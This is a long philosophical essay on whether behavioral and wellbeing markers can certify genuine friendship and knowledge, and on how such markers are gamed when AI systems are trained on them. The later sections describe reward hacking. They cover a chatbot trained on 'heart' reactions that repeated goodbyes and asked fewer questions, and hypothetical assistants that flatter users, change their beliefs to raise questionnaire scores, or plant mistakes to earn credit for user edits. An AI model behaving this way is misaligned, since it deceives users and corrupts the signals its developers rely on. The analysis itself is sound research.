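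### What a friend would have done

Philip Pettit, in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), explains what is missing in cases like that of the neighbours. Friends favour each other, meaning that they give each other attention, help and special consideration. Pettit argues that friendship also requires this favour to be robust, so that it would continue if various things were different. Applied to the records a developer might collect, the argument runs as follows:

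1. A friend favours you as things actually are.
2. Someone may favour you just as much only because it happens to suit them, and that person is not your friend, even if it suits them for the rest of your life.
3. Since both people do the same things for you, the difference must lie in what they would do if it stopped suiting them.
4. Friendship therefore requires favour that would persist in a range of circumstances, many of which will never arise.
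5. A record of behavior covers only the circumstances that did arise.
6. So no record of behavior, however long, guarantees that somebody is a friend.

The fourth step needs a limit, which Pettit allows. Hardly any friendship would survive every possible change, and nobody has to keep favouring a friend who turns out to be a murderer. But the limit is vague. If the acquaintance would stand by the newcomer through unemployment but not through a move to another continent, people may disagree about whether that is friendship, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

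One can also doubt the third step. A man might care deeply for his friend but become indifferent to everyone if he took a certain drug, which he never will. He seems to be a good friend now, even though his favour would stop if he took it. Someone else might help you whatever happens because a blackmailer forces him to. His help is very robust, but he isn't your friend. These cases suggest that friendship depends on why a person helps, and that what they would do in other circumstances is usually a good sign of their motives. Pettit can accept much of the second example, since he wants the favour to come from the right kind of attachment. The sixth step holds either way, because a record of behavior contains neither a person's motives nor what they would have done in other circumstances.

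It is less clear why anyone should care about help they will never need, a puzzle that resembles the swamping problem about knowledge. If a true friend and a fair-weather friend both do everything you ever need, the true friend's reliability seems to add nothing, just as insurance you never claim on seems a waste of money. The security that insurance gives you doesn't settle the matter, because someone with a false friend may feel just as secure. To resist the argument, one has to agree with Nagel that it is good to have someone who really cares about you, apart from anything they do as a result.

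A longer record does help, because it covers more circumstances. Suppose the acquaintance has helped in every one of n independent crises of a similar kind. The highest rate of failure p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 5 per cent level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With three crises, p is 63 per cent, so a perfect record is compatible with an acquaintance who would fail the newcomer more often than not. With thirty, p falls to about 10 per cent, but few people go through thirty crises. The calculation also covers only the kinds of crisis that have occurred. If she has never lost her job, a record of help with broken legs doesn't show what the acquaintance would do if she did.

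### Cases that go wrong in each direction

An elderly widower's family pays a woman to visit him twice a week. For six years she has remembered his stories, told him about her own children and held his hand in hospital. Almost any count of reciprocal behavior would classify this as genuine friendship. It may be, since people often become fond of those they are paid to look after. But her wages explain the visits equally well, and the record can't distinguish the two explanations unless it shows what she does when the pay stops or that she visits on her day off. Nobody has been cheated if everyone understands the arrangement. But it would be a mistake to train a system on this case as an example of friendship, because the system might learn only to supply visits.

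Two women who were inseparable at university might not speak for ten years. Then one rings the other from an airport, and within an hour they are talking as they used to. A measure of their reciprocal behavior at any time during those ten years would have been zero. Aristotle says that distance interrupts the activity of friendship but not the friendship itself, much as a person asleep still has the virtues she isn't using. But he adds that a long absence seems to make people forget their friendship, so he wouldn't assume that friendship survives every silence. If neither woman had ever rung, a researcher could not have told their silence from that of two people who had lost interest.

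A man who has had a severe stroke can't write, speak or do anything for the friend who visits him. A measure of how evenly the two help each other would classify the visitor as exploited or the patient as a false friend. Measuring how each responds to the other's needs works better, because the patient's failure to help wouldn't count against him when he can't. But someone has to judge what he is capable of, which is easy in this case but not when a friend has withdrawn because of depression and looks like someone who has stopped caring.

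A companion chatbot can do well on nearly everything researchers might count. It replies at once and remembers the name of the newcomer's sister. If she tells it about a lonely childhood, it can make up a similar story about itself. It will call her a friend if she asks, so it passes even the test of whether both parties name each other as friends. But much of this behavior is weaker evidence of friendship than it would be from a person. The chatbot gives up nothing comparable to the sleep a human friend loses by answering at three in the morning, so in Tooby and Cosmides's terms its answer is very little evidence of commitment.

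Pettit's test gives an odd result for a chatbot. The chatbot might be just as attentive if the newcomer became poor, ill or disagreeable, and in that respect it would be more robust than many human friends. But its attention might end if she stopped paying or its company changed the software. Even if the price and software stayed the same, it would be unclear whether the attention came from the right kind of attachment, or from any attachment at all. Weijers and Munn would ask whether the chatbot has good intentions towards her, and Tiberius whether it cares. Trials of AI companions can measure whether users feel less lonely, but that doesn't show whether the chatbots mean well or care about them.

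### In defence of judging by conduct

So far the standard may seem unfairly high. Nobody has direct access to another person's motives, and most of us aren't especially good at knowing our own. A man may sincerely promise to stand by his friend through anything, then fail to do it when the time comes. His friend would learn more from watching him for ten years than from any declaration. People do seem to know who many of their friends are, and if sustained conduct can't show them, it is hard to see what could.

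The example of the deceived businessman is also persuasive partly because Kagan gives the deceivers clear motives. The children wanted the car and the neighbours wanted donations. Pretending takes effort, and people usually keep it up because they gain something by it. A researcher who knew what each person stood to gain could look at how they behaved when there was nothing to gain, such as during the year the car was being repaired. If someone has been kind for thirty years, through illness, unemployment and a bad divorce, and has gained nothing by it, anyone who suspects an act has to explain why they kept it up. Under Pettit's argument, such a record can't guarantee that the friendship is real, but it can still be strong evidence.

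This helps much more with long records of a full life than with the records developers are likely to have. A month of messages between the newcomer and her acquaintance includes few occasions on which a friend and a flatterer would act differently. When it includes none, "don't know" is a more accurate label than "genuine" or "counterfeit". Training only on the few informative cases would leave a system with far less data. A platform that rewards people for interacting with their friends would supply far more, but most of it would cover routine exchanges in which a friend and a flatterer act alike.

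Talking, helping and spending time together are arguably part of friendship as well as evidence of it. Aristotle distinguishes friendship from goodwill, which a person can feel towards a stranger or an athlete he has never met. He calls goodwill a kind of inactive friendship, which becomes real friendship only with time and familiarity. On this view, someone who wished the newcomer well from a distance but never called, helped or listened would be an admirer at most.

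If so, a system that got people to visit each other more would produce a real part of friendship, provided the visits were at all like visits between friends. But the widower's companion makes the same visits, and whether they are part of a friendship depends partly on why she comes.

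## What wellbeing measures can and cannot certify

The widower's family could also ask him how he is. If he is less lonely and more satisfied with his life than before the visits began, the visits have probably been good for him. But his answers can certify that his visitor is a real friend only if a counterfeit friend would have led to noticeably different answers, and the same condition applies to using wellbeing scores to certify knowledge. Developers would find it convenient if wellbeing scores met this condition, because one short questionnaire could then check every good on the list, whereas delayed tests only work for knowledge and records of help only for friendship.

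### The questions people answer

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, including that one is satisfied with one's life and that one would change almost nothing if one could live it again. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. None of the statements mentions friends or knowledge, so people may be thinking of different things when they answer, such as a marriage or a pension.

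The PERMA Profiler, published by Butler and Kern in 2016, is more specific. It has 23 questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Three concern relationships: how much help and support people get when they need it, how loved they feel, and how satisfied they are with their personal relationships. No question tests knowledge, and the closest ones are about making progress towards goals.

Loneliness scales are even narrower. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often they feel, for example, "no longer close to anyone". *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) used a three-question version about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

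People answer nearly all of these questions by consulting their own feelings, so someone with false friends can truthfully report that he feels loved, as the businessman whose family deceived him would have.

### Two weeks without AI

The scales are better suited to questions about groups, such as whether people have more or less company when they use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day, and used a browser extension to block the assistants' websites.

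Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity. Some wrote afterwards that they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked ChatGPT for. So an assistant that never pretends to be a friend may still reduce the contact that friendships depend on.

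Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. The fourteen-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Its members also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant when the experiment ended.

The main result is imprecise, since the reported p-value implies that the true fall in loneliness over the two weeks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Dropout also differed between the groups, with about 76 per cent of the fourteen-day group answering the follow-up and 66 per cent of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. Adjusting for dropout at the end of the main experiment gave similar estimates, but no adjustment can rule out that people who knew they were giving up AI expected to feel less lonely.

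If the results are right, a developer who measured only loneliness would conclude that ChatGPT was harming people's social lives, while one who measured only general wellbeing would see no problem. The two measures could easily differ this way because general wellbeing also depends on health, money and work, so a small change in someone's social life may hardly affect it. But they may disagree less than they seem to. At the follow-up, the estimated gain in general wellbeing was 0.065 standard deviations, with enough uncertainty that the true gain could be as large as the fall in loneliness.

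Other studies have found clearer disagreements between measures. Sahandi and Banks sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five types, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt very close to it. A person's type accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in how far the AI satisfied their need for closeness and care, but only 4 per cent of the variation in loneliness. A company would have a strong reason to make its system more intimate if it rewarded the system for satisfying that need, but very little reason if it rewarded the system for reducing loneliness.

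### Companion chatbots, in trials and in surveys

The results of randomized trials of companion chatbots depend heavily on what researchers compare the chatbots with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews the more encouraging trials, including some from papers De Freitas co-wrote. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Using one daily for a week brought relief each day, but the relief did not build up. In a six-week trial, college students given a wellness chatbot improved in wellbeing relative to students given nothing.

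Chatbots have done less well when compared with other daily activities. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, some texted another student, some chatted with a supportive chatbot and others wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9 per cent. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

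Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. They found no difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. But by the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial with about 78 people finishing in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had improved their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but they did not tend to score higher on the social health scale.

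In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some got a cold, formal version, and others got one that joked, confided in them and showed interest in them. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People grew sadder about conversations ending even as they felt less understood, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. First-day ratings would have exaggerated how much people would like the warm versions a month later, and a marker based on attachment would have favoured a product that wasn't measurably helping them.

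In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied whether 981 people talked to a chatbot by text or voice, and on personal or impersonal topics, over four weeks. They detected no significant effects of these differences on loneliness or time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one helps.

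Surveys can follow people for longer, but the researchers don't control who uses a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. There was no significant decline on a broader measure of social connection, although people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

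Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed closely involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing and spent less time with people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link. This fits the idea that chatbots crowd out human company. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people who had become unhappy may instead have seen less of their friends and turned to a chatbot. The estimated effects were also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of earlier use.

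There is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can make people feel better for an evening, but not much evidence that a general companion app improves their lives over several weeks. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker and comes mainly from surveys. The deactivation trial is randomized, but most of its participants weren't using AI as a companion.

### Advice that people follow

One might hope for clearer results from advice, since people can act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. (So did 60 per cent of the control group, because the chatbot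 gave advice about hobbies too.)

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and wellbeing into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. This isn't surprising after 20 minutes of thinking about a problem. At the follow-up, there was no detectable difference between the groups. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the study can't show how either would have fared without one.

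People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this gap was, if anything, larger for advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later. A company that looked only at its advice-seeking users might mistake the gap for proof that the advice worked.

Wellbeing scores don't show whether the advice was good. If GPT-4o persuaded a man to apologise to his sister, and they are now speaking again, his score after three weeks may be the same as before. Advice that flattered him could also have left it unchanged.

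### Training for wellbeing instead of approval

Anderson and colleagues cite this trial in their argument for the opt-in mode described earlier. They define wellbeing as how much an interaction supports a person's long-term functioning and life outcomes, which can involve considerable discomfort, as it does for a woman in labour or an athlete in the gym. They suggest evaluating whole studies using both the two general scales and outcomes specific to the decision in question.

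One objection to training assistants for wellbeing is that they might be preachy, whereas ordinary preference training produces assistants that most people like. Proponents reply that nobody would have to use the new mode. Another objection is that follow-ups with users are noisy and invade their privacy. Proponents accept that measurement is difficult and want follow-ups to be voluntary and brief, but they point out that companies already train on proxies such as engagement, which can also affect people's lives in the long run without anyone checking.

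The third objection is paternalism, since a system that pursues someone's long-term good may push its developers' values on them. Under the proposal, users would choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The system would briefly explain any pushback, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels would still steer people. The last objection is that companies could get the same benefits by redesigning the product without changing the model's training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained to win approval would keep working against such a design.

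The reply about noise seems the weakest. Even if engagement is a worse target, a follow-up questionnaire could still be too noisy to train on. If giving up AI for two weeks changed loneliness by only 0.10 standard deviations, one conversation will usually change it by far less. Making the mode optional also makes its effect harder to measure, because people who ask for a coach probably differ from people who don't. To measure that effect, a company would have to make some of the users who want the mode wait for it.

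The proposal also tries to avoid choosing between theories of wellbeing, which is reasonable for a position paper but harder to do in training. A company that rewards its system for raising scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale will, in practice, treat anything that makes people less satisfied as a failure.

### Truths that hurt and friends who die

If objective-list theorists are right, a friendship or a piece of knowledge can benefit someone while lowering their score on a wellbeing measure. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her sort through her late brother's papers, and they show that he cheated their mother out of her savings. This is important knowledge about someone she loved, and she may be glad to have it, but it may also leave her less satisfied with her life for years. In that case, an assistant trained to increase her life satisfaction would have scored higher by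 not helping her sort the papers.

Suppose a man nurses his closest friend through a last illness. The friendship may never have been deeper than in those months, but his mood is low throughout, and after the funeral his loneliness score jumps. If he had cared less, he would have scored better. Grief is mainly evidence of the mourner's attachment, so it can't certify that the friendship was real either. De Freitas reports that Replika users expected to mourn losing their AI companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, and less only than losing a pet, but this is little evidence of whether Replika cared for them.

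Nozick's experience machine produces the opposite error. A woman who spends her life on it, believing she has devoted friends and has made great discoveries, could score 35 out of 35 on the Satisfaction with Life Scale. On the PERMA Profiler, she would accurately give a 10 for how loved she feels, but she would also sincerely and falsely give a 10 for how much help she gets from others when she needs it.

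Ordinary counterfeits are less perfect than the machine, so a later score can be some evidence against them. A flatterer may lose interest and leave the person he flattered lonely. But the evidence is usually weak. Suppose 60 per cent of people in the newcomer's position are more satisfied after a year if their new friend is genuine. If the friend is a flatterer, 50 per cent still are, because many of them have also found a better flat or job. If the chance that her acquaintance is a true friend was 50 per cent to begin with, learning that she is more satisfied raises it to only about 55 per cent.

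### If a good never shows

Some philosophers would object that a good which never shows in how someone's life goes for them doesn't benefit them at all. Peter Railton argued that it would be an intolerably alienated view of a person's good to suppose that it might completely fail to engage them. If an old schoolfriend in another country thinks of you fondly every day but never writes, and you never find out, it is hard to believe that your life is better for it. The same goes for a fact that you learned at school and have never thought about, used or enjoyed since. An objective-list theorist can answer that fond thoughts alone aren't friendship and that the fact was trivial. But the more they rely on such answers, the more it seems that a good has to make some difference to a person's life.

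This strongly supports measuring outcomes of some kind. It supports questionnaires less, because a good can visibly change someone's life without raising their score. The woman who read her brother's papers may visit her mother more often, stop comparing herself with him and be more careful about whom she trusts.

For a hedonist, a good enough questionnaire could measure everything that matters for wellbeing. It still couldn't certify that a friend was genuine, because the person would give the same answers about a perfect counterfeit. The hedonist should say that developers don't need the label "genuine" as far as the person's own wellbeing is concerned. That position is consistent, but it abandons the distinction between real and counterfeit friends that developers were supposed to use outcomes to make.

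### The same number a year later

The same score can also mean different things at different times. People get used to improvements in their lives, so the lift in satisfaction from a new friendship may fade while the friendship lasts. Waiting gives a flatterer more time to reveal himself, but it can make a true friend's benefit harder to detect. If the lift starts at 0.27 standard deviations and halves every six months, it is about 0.07 after a year, and a study would need around 3,400 people per group to detect it, compared with 215 at the start.

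People also change how they use a scale, which psychologists call response shift. Before she moved, the newcomer may have rated the support in her life 6 out of 10, having never had a close friend to compare it with. After a year with one, she gives it a 6 again, but now thinks the support she had before was a 4. Her support has improved by two points on her present standard, but the questionnaire shows no change. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the friendship itself changed her standard, and people in the comparison group who made no such friend would still be using the old one.

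Researchers sometimes deal with this by asking people to rate their earlier life again. That would recover the two points if she remembers that life accurately. But how people remember the past depends partly on how they feel now, and someone charmed by a flatterer may decide she was miserable before she met him.

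## How markers are gamed

In most of the studies described so far, nobody had much reason to push the outcome up. Once a marker earns a person money or a system reward, both tend to find ways of raising it without supplying the good. A flatterer may convince the newcomer that her old life was miserable, but he is unlikely to do it to change her answers on a questionnaire. If a company trained a chatbot on those answers, training would favour messages that convinced her of this, because they raise the reward.

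### Gaming and improving

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) state more generally, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, that a measure is no longer useful once it becomes a goal in itself.

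Trying to raise a score isn't always gaming. A pupil who studies because she has a test coming raises her score by learning, which is what the test was for. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. A fourth, cheating, is plainly gaming. The other three are reallocating time to tested material, aligning lessons with the test and coaching pupils in its format. These can be good or bad, depending on what the pupils miss as a result.

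Since gaming needn't be intentional, a tutor that training has pushed towards short, catchy sentences has gamed a memory test just as surely as a teacher who copied out the answers. A marker can rise without the good in at least four ways:

1. Someone produces the marker directly, for example by teaching a pupil the answers to next month's questions.
2. Someone neglects whatever the marker doesn't cover.
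3. Someone selects people who would have scored well anyway.
4. Someone influences the report or the test, so that the same pupil or the same friendship gets a better score.

### When the counterfeits adapt

Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases of apparent friendship, of which 700 are genuine. The marker passes 80 per cent of the genuine cases and 20 per cent of the counterfeits. So 560 genuine cases and 60 counterfeits pass. About 90 per cent of the cases that pass are genuine, and the developer decides to train on them.

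Training then rewards anything that passes. Suppose the counterfeits change until 90 per cent of them pass, and increase from 300 of the 1,000 cases to 700 because they are easier to supply than friendships.

| | Genuine passes | Counterfeit passes | Share of all cases that pass | Share of passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 560 | 60 | 62% | 90% |
| Counterfeits adapt | 560 | 270 | 83% | 67% |
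| Counterfeits adapt and multiply | 240 | 630 | 87% | 28% |

The overall pass rate rises at every step, from 62 to 87 per cent, while the number of genuine friendships falls from 700 to 300. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the system was doing very well.

By the middle row, counterfeits already pass more often than friendships do, so a pass slightly lowers the chance that a case is genuine, from 70 per cent to 67. Of the 170 cases that fail, 140 are genuine. The developer's original figure of 90 per cent was correct when they measured it, but training on the marker then broke its link to the outcome. Validating a marker once, before anyone trains on it, therefore gives little protection. With the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats and increased deaths, the link between marker and outcome broke without anyone gaming the marker.

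### Paid by the grade level

In 1969 the school system of Texarkana, Arkansas, hired a private firm for a programme to reduce dropping out, and agreed to pay it according to how far pupils' achievement rose above a guaranteed minimum of one grade level. Early reports in 1970 indicated success. GAO's *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment* reports that the results became doubtful when it came out that the firm was "teaching to the tests". It had taught pupils the answers to particular questions on the final test. The firm replied, more or less correctly, that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal.

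The idea spread anyway. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, counted nearly 100 school districts that had tried it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal anti-poverty agency, ran an experiment in 1970–71 with six firms in 18 districts, at a cost of about $6 million. It concluded that the firms did not do significantly better than ordinary schools. Based on the pupils' results, the firms earned an average of only 33 per cent of the maximum payment. But GAO, the federal government's auditor, found that most of the experimental and control groups weren't comparable to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much of such gains remains once a firm can't teach the answers.

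Outright cheating is less interesting than other ways of inflating scores, because better security can stop it. In the 1990s Kentucky introduced a demanding test designed around the state's own standards for what pupils should learn. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Koretz later wrote in Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious examples of score inflation in the research came from Kentucky. He gave two reasons why a well-designed test doesn't prevent it. Teachers drop important material that isn't on the test. And next year's test usually resembles this year's in content, format and scoring, so teachers can prepare pupils for it without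 teaching the subject.

Scores can become inflated even when no money depends on them. Koretz told Tes, a British magazine for teachers, that this can happen wherever teachers come to think that scores are what will matter for them. So a developer who never trains on a marker, but announces every month which team's tutor scored highest on it, might get some of the same distortion.

Phelps disputes this account in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blaming score inflation on lax test security and not at all on the stakes. Lax security surely explains some cases, including Texarkana. But tighter security wouldn't stop a teacher from noticing that the geometry question is always about triangles.

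Researchers usually look for score inflation by comparing results on a high-stakes test with results on a low-stakes one. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared American states' own tests, which matter more to schools, with a national test. Across 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic, state test results improved by about 0.05 standard deviations more than national test results. Since 2015, state test results have risen by an average of 0.041 every two years, while national test results have fallen by 0.008. Some of the gap may not be inflation, because states teach to their own curricula and the national test covers somewhat different material. The gap also varied widely, from nothing in 2011–13 to 0.085 in the next two years.

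These results also suggest that Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is too strong, because an inflated marker can exaggerate progress and still carry information about who is making it. States with larger gains on their own tests tended to have larger gains on the national test. After allowing for measurement error, reardon and colleagues estimate the correlation at 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 since 2015, and it could be higher if the state tests contain errors that the main estimate does not account for.

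### What nobody measured, and who was left out

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how a reward can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. Its example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

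In the model, the burden of a job depends on the total attention it takes, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. Suppose a teacher spends six hours a week on drill and four on discussion, and a bonus for test scores moves her to nine and one. Her pupils learn more basic skills, and their scores are correct, but they lose what they would have learned from discussion, which nobody recorded. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder the neglected tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well. For a developer, the equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave the marker out of training.

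They also suggest the less drastic solution of putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could train one system hard on delayed vocabulary tests and keep test scores out of the reward for a second system, which discusses the pupil's essays with her. This would keep test scores from distorting the second system's behavior, but the vocabulary system might still take up too much of the pupil's evening, since her attention is limited and that system's reward rises with the time she gives it.

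Selection can also raise a score even when every result is accurate. Suppose 200 pupils start with a tutor. Half are keen, and 80 per cent of them pass the delayed test. The other half are struggling, and 50 per cent of them pass, for an overall rate of 65 per cent. If 50 of the struggling pupils find the tutor so tiresome that they leave, 105 of the remaining 150 pass, and the rate rises to 70 per cent although nobody has learned more. Counting everyone who started would expose this, but only if the developers can still test the pupils who left.

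Schools do something similar without losing any pupils. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists triage among the unintended results of holding schools to account for scores, alongside score inflation, a narrowed curriculum and cheating. Triage means concentrating on pupils just below the pass mark, because helping those far below it takes more work and doesn't change the statistics. Education Week reported that Koretz also described schools moving good teachers to where they would raise scores most.

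### A heart at the end of the conversation

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, directly tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot on a sign of users' approval. They worked at Meta, where users can mark a chatbot's reply with a heart, called a "love" reaction. A heart is closer to a rating than to an outcome, because people give it during the conversation. But the researchers chose it partly because it predicted an outcome. People who gave hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days after they first tried it.

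Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received. They then trained three new versions, rewarding all three for predicted helpfulness and safety. They also rewarded one a little for predicted hearts and another three times as much. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

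| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a conversation on a warm note, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Training picked up this association but not the reason for it. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye to people who had typed nonsense, then repeated it at every turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

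The predictor worked, since hearts did increase, but a heart became a less reliable sign of a good conversation. The researchers don't report whether users of the new versions came back more often, though return visits were part of the reason for choosing hearts.

Not all of the change was clearly bad. The most visible difference was a more cheerful tone, which may have benefited people who like cheerful replies. The helpfulness score is a model's prediction of what paid annotators would prefer, so its fall shows that one kind of approval replaced another. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a counterfeit friend would do best. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true replies from false ones. Repeated goodbyes are among the easiest tricks to notice. If training had produced a subtler one, such as agreeing slightly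 too readily that the user's sister was in the wrong, nobody might have thought to count it.

### Comments, streaks and messages nobody wrote

Social media companies have used markers much closer to reciprocal behavior. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing internal documents, that the new ranking gave a post one point for a "like" and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. Ten people arguing at length under a post would earn it as many points as 300 people liking it.

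A long comment between friends is a reasonable sign that they care what the other thinks, but insults also tend to provoke long comments. According to the same documents, a political party in Poland told Facebook that it had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to about 80 per cent negative because of Facebook's ranking change. The company disputed that the change was to blame for society's divisions, and it surely wasn't the only cause. In this case the party was gaming the marker, rather than the company or the friends whose contact it was supposed to measure.

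On Snapchat, a "streak" is the number of consecutive days on which two people have each sent the other a picture or video. Neither person can keep it going alone, so it is a stricter test of reciprocity than most researchers use. The balance score described earlier would be close to 1 for any long streak. But teenagers have kept streaks alive by sending pictures of the floor to everyone on a list, and by having a friend log in with their password while they were away on holiday. For some pairs the daily picture is a real greeting, while others would be relieved if the streak stopped, and the length of a streak doesn't show which pairs are which.

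When an assistant writes and sends messages for its user, keeping in touch no longer takes even the few seconds needed to send a picture of the floor. Suppose the newcomer and her acquaintance each tell their assistant to keep in touch with people. Her assistant finds the date of his interview in an old message and wishes him luck. His assistant thanks her and asks how her mother's operation went. Replies are prompt, and each side discloses about as much as the other. After three months the record looks like a flourishing friendship, although neither person has read any of the messages.

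Asking about someone's operation used to be good evidence of friendship because the person asking had to remember it and take the trouble. If 60 per cent of true friends would have asked, and 20 per cent of other acquaintances, a question raises the chance of friendship from 50 to 75 per cent. If assistants raise those figures to 95 and 90 per cent, the same question raises the chance only to 51 per cent. The evidence becomes this weak even for people who never use an assistant, because researchers can't tell which messages people wrote themselves.

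Excluding every message that an assistant touched would be a mistake, because people also use assistants to keep up real relationships. A man who loves his friends but finds writing painful, perhaps because of dyslexia or a stroke, may use an assistant to say what he means. Someone who asks for a reminder to ring her brother and then talks to him for an hour has used software to be a better sister. The test should be whether a person gave the exchange any attention, and a company might look for signs of this, such as whether the user read the reply or changed the draft. But if the company rewarded its assistant for those signs, the assistant could produce them by leaving a small mistake in every draft for the user to correct.

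### The three markers compared

The same four kinds of gaming look quite different for each marker.

| Kind of gaming | Tested retention | Reciprocal behavior | Wellbeing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the marker directly | Teach the answers to likely questions | Prompt or automate messages and favours | Cheer people up on the day of the questionnaire |
| Neglecting what nobody measures | Drop discussion, writing and curiosity | Increase contact whatever the motives behind it | Steer people away from painful truths |
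| Selecting people | Put off pupils who struggle | Recruit people who are already sociable | Recruit people at a low point, who would recover anyway |
| Influencing the report or the test | Make the first test hard, so that the gain looks larger | Encourage pairs to list each other as friends | Persuade people that they used to be worse off |

Tested retention seems the hardest marker to game, provided someone independent writes new questions and supervises the test. Students whose tutors hand over answers do badly on such a test. Reciprocal behavior is probably easier to fake than it once was. Wellbeing scores are hard to raise honestly because even good friendships shift them only a little, so a small nudge to how people answer makes a comparatively large difference.

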